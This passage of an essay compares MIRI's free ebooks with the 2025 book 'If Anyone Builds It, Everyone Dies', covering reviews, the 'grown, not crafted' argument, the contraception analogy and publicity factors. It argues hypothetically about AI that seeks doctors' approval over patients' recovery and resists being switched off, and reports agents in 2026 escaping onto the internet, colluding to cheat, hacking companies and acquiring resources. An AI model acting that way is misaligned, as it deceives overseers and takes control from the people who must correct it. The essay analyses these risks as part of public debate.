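MIRI hoped to raise $6 million in that appeal, including matching funds, and later reported raising just over $1.8 million. The shortfall is weak evidence about the book's readers, because MIRI had not held a fundraiser for six years and did not know whether people who had once funded mathematics would fund a publicity campaign.

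The book at least reached reviewers outside MIRI's usual circle. *The Guardian*, *The Atlantic*, *New Scientist* and the *New York Times* all reviewed it, while the best-known review of *Smarter Than Us* appeared in a transhumanist magazine. Opinions varied widely. David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow", and Stephen Marche of the *New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual.

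The book also gave opponents a single text to answer. When Loosemore attacked MIRI's argument in 2014, he had to piece it together from an FAQ and an academic chapter. *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces, with comments, an essay by staff at the AI company Mechanize. They complained that AI safety had no standard argument to respond to, and chose this book because it came closest to "a canonical case for AI doom".

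The book was still in the news a year later. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for its first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress that January. They celebrated by giving away 1,000 electronic copies through Amazon.

### From written goals to trained ones

In *Smarter Than Us*, a programmer chooses a machine's goal but leaves something out, and the machine cures cancer by killing everyone. Repairing the written instruction may be hopeless, but someone can at least read it and find fault with it.

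Yudkowsky and Soares describe machines for which nobody writes such a sentence. A modern AI is a neural network with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Engineers run it on examples, score what it does and let a training program change the numbers to raise the score. After enough rounds the system is useful, but its makers cannot tell from the numbers what it is trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". If a chatbot threatens a journalist, its developers cannot find the line of code responsible and delete it.

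watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, an article on a Swiss news site, identifies evolution as the authors' favourite comparison. Their example is contraception, which Yudkowsky had already used in *Rationality*: natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes, but they ended up wanting sex instead.

Before contraception existed, someone who wanted sex and someone who wanted descendants would often have behaved alike. Selection acted on behaviour, so it did little to favour the desire for descendants over the desire for sex. The difference became obvious only once contraception was available. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could likewise behave well throughout training and pursue something else afterwards.

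Suppose engineers train a medical AI by rewarding it whenever doctors approve its treatment plans. The resulting system's goal might be to help patients recover, or it might be to get the doctors' approval. As long as the doctors can recognise a good plan, a system with either goal will propose good plans and earn the same reward. The two systems may propose different plans once the plans become too complicated for doctors to check. Adding "and do not kill anyone" to the instructions, as Armstrong's programmer does, would not change the goal of getting approval into the goal of helping patients recover.

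The example of contraception is more important in the 2025 book than it was in *Rationality*, because Yudkowsky and Soares use it to explain why engineers do not get the goal they train for. This explanation also leaves the book less open to the objection, prominent in the 2023 dispute over language models, that machines now understand ordinary requests.

Much of the older argument remains. A machine with the wrong goal would still have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever that goal was. The article in watson compares this to driving, since a driver needs petrol for any destination. People would still lose their chance to correct the machine once it became powerful enough. But the argument no longer depends on a sudden intelligence explosion, which gave Muehlhauser's book its title. Gradual improvement is enough if AI systems eventually surpass people at nearly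 everything.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk*, thought the change in technology should have changed Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion too, and complained that it hadn't. Engineers train the most capable systems on human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. In the ebooks, the difficulty was that nobody could write all those values down. If a machine now picks up many of them from its training data, being grown may be a reason for hope.

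A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on a particular technology. MIRI had thought it would be hard to give good goals even to a machine whose makers fully understood it, so a machine that nobody understands should be harder still. That is a fair defence of the claim that the problem is difficult, but it does not answer Collier's point about the training data, since a system might be harder to inspect and still start out closer to what people want. Finding out how far a trained system's goals stray from the intended ones requires studying actual systems. Evolution is a poor guide because it involved no training on text.

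By the anniversary the authors could cite more recent cases from the summer of 2026, when groups of AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, worked together to cheat on their tasks and hacked other companies. Yudkowsky and colleagues also describe the agents as acquiring resources. This behaviour fits the 2025 explanation better than Armstrong's, because it is hard to blame on a badly worded sentence. It is also some evidence that capable systems will seek resources as a means to other things, but it falls far short of showing that they would cause the extinction in the title.

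Some readers were not persuaded by that last step. In *Book review*, Williams (2026) wrote that the book had taught him things about machine learning that he had not fully grasped, but he asked why a superintelligence would share the drive to consume everything, which he associated with American capitalism. According to the book's argument, it needs no such drive, only a goal that more resources would help it reach. Williams either missed this point or did not believe it. MIRI had been trying to explain it to newcomers since before the ebooks.

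### What this says about free ebooks

The 2025 book almost certainly reached more people than any of the ebooks did in its first year. It is tempting to conclude that MIRI should have charged for them and found a publisher. But much else was different:

| | The ebooks, 2013–2015 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | MIRI | Little, Brown |
| Price | From $0 | $30 list price |
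| Publicity | MIRI's blog and newsletter, LessWrong | Interviews, press reviews, celebrity endorsements |
| The authors | Known mainly to people already interested in AI or rationality | Yudkowsky had written for *TIME* and given a TED talk |
| Public interest in AI | Low until 2014 | Almost three years after the release of ChatGPT |

Any of these could explain much of the gap, and several reinforce one another. A publisher can get a book into shops, and newspapers are more likely to review a book that shops sell, particularly if its subject is already in the news. Nobody released the same text in the same month as both a free download and a hardback, so there is no way to separate the effect of price from the other factors.

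The bestseller list is also an unfair measure because it ranks books by sales. Free downloads from MIRI's website are not sales, so *Smarter Than Us* could have had a hundred thousand readers that way and never appeared on the list.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a closer comparison, since it came out in the same year as Armstrong's book and dealt with the same danger. It became a bestseller and was more successful than Armstrong's book, even though it was much harder to read and Armstrong's was free. Public interest in AI in 2025 cannot explain its success. But Bostrom also had an Oxford post, a university press and a recommendation from Elon Musk, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of price either.

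Williams received a free copy of the 2025 book but at first didn't read it because he thought the title was absurdly exaggerated. He opened it only after repeatedly seeing people mention it, including some he respected.
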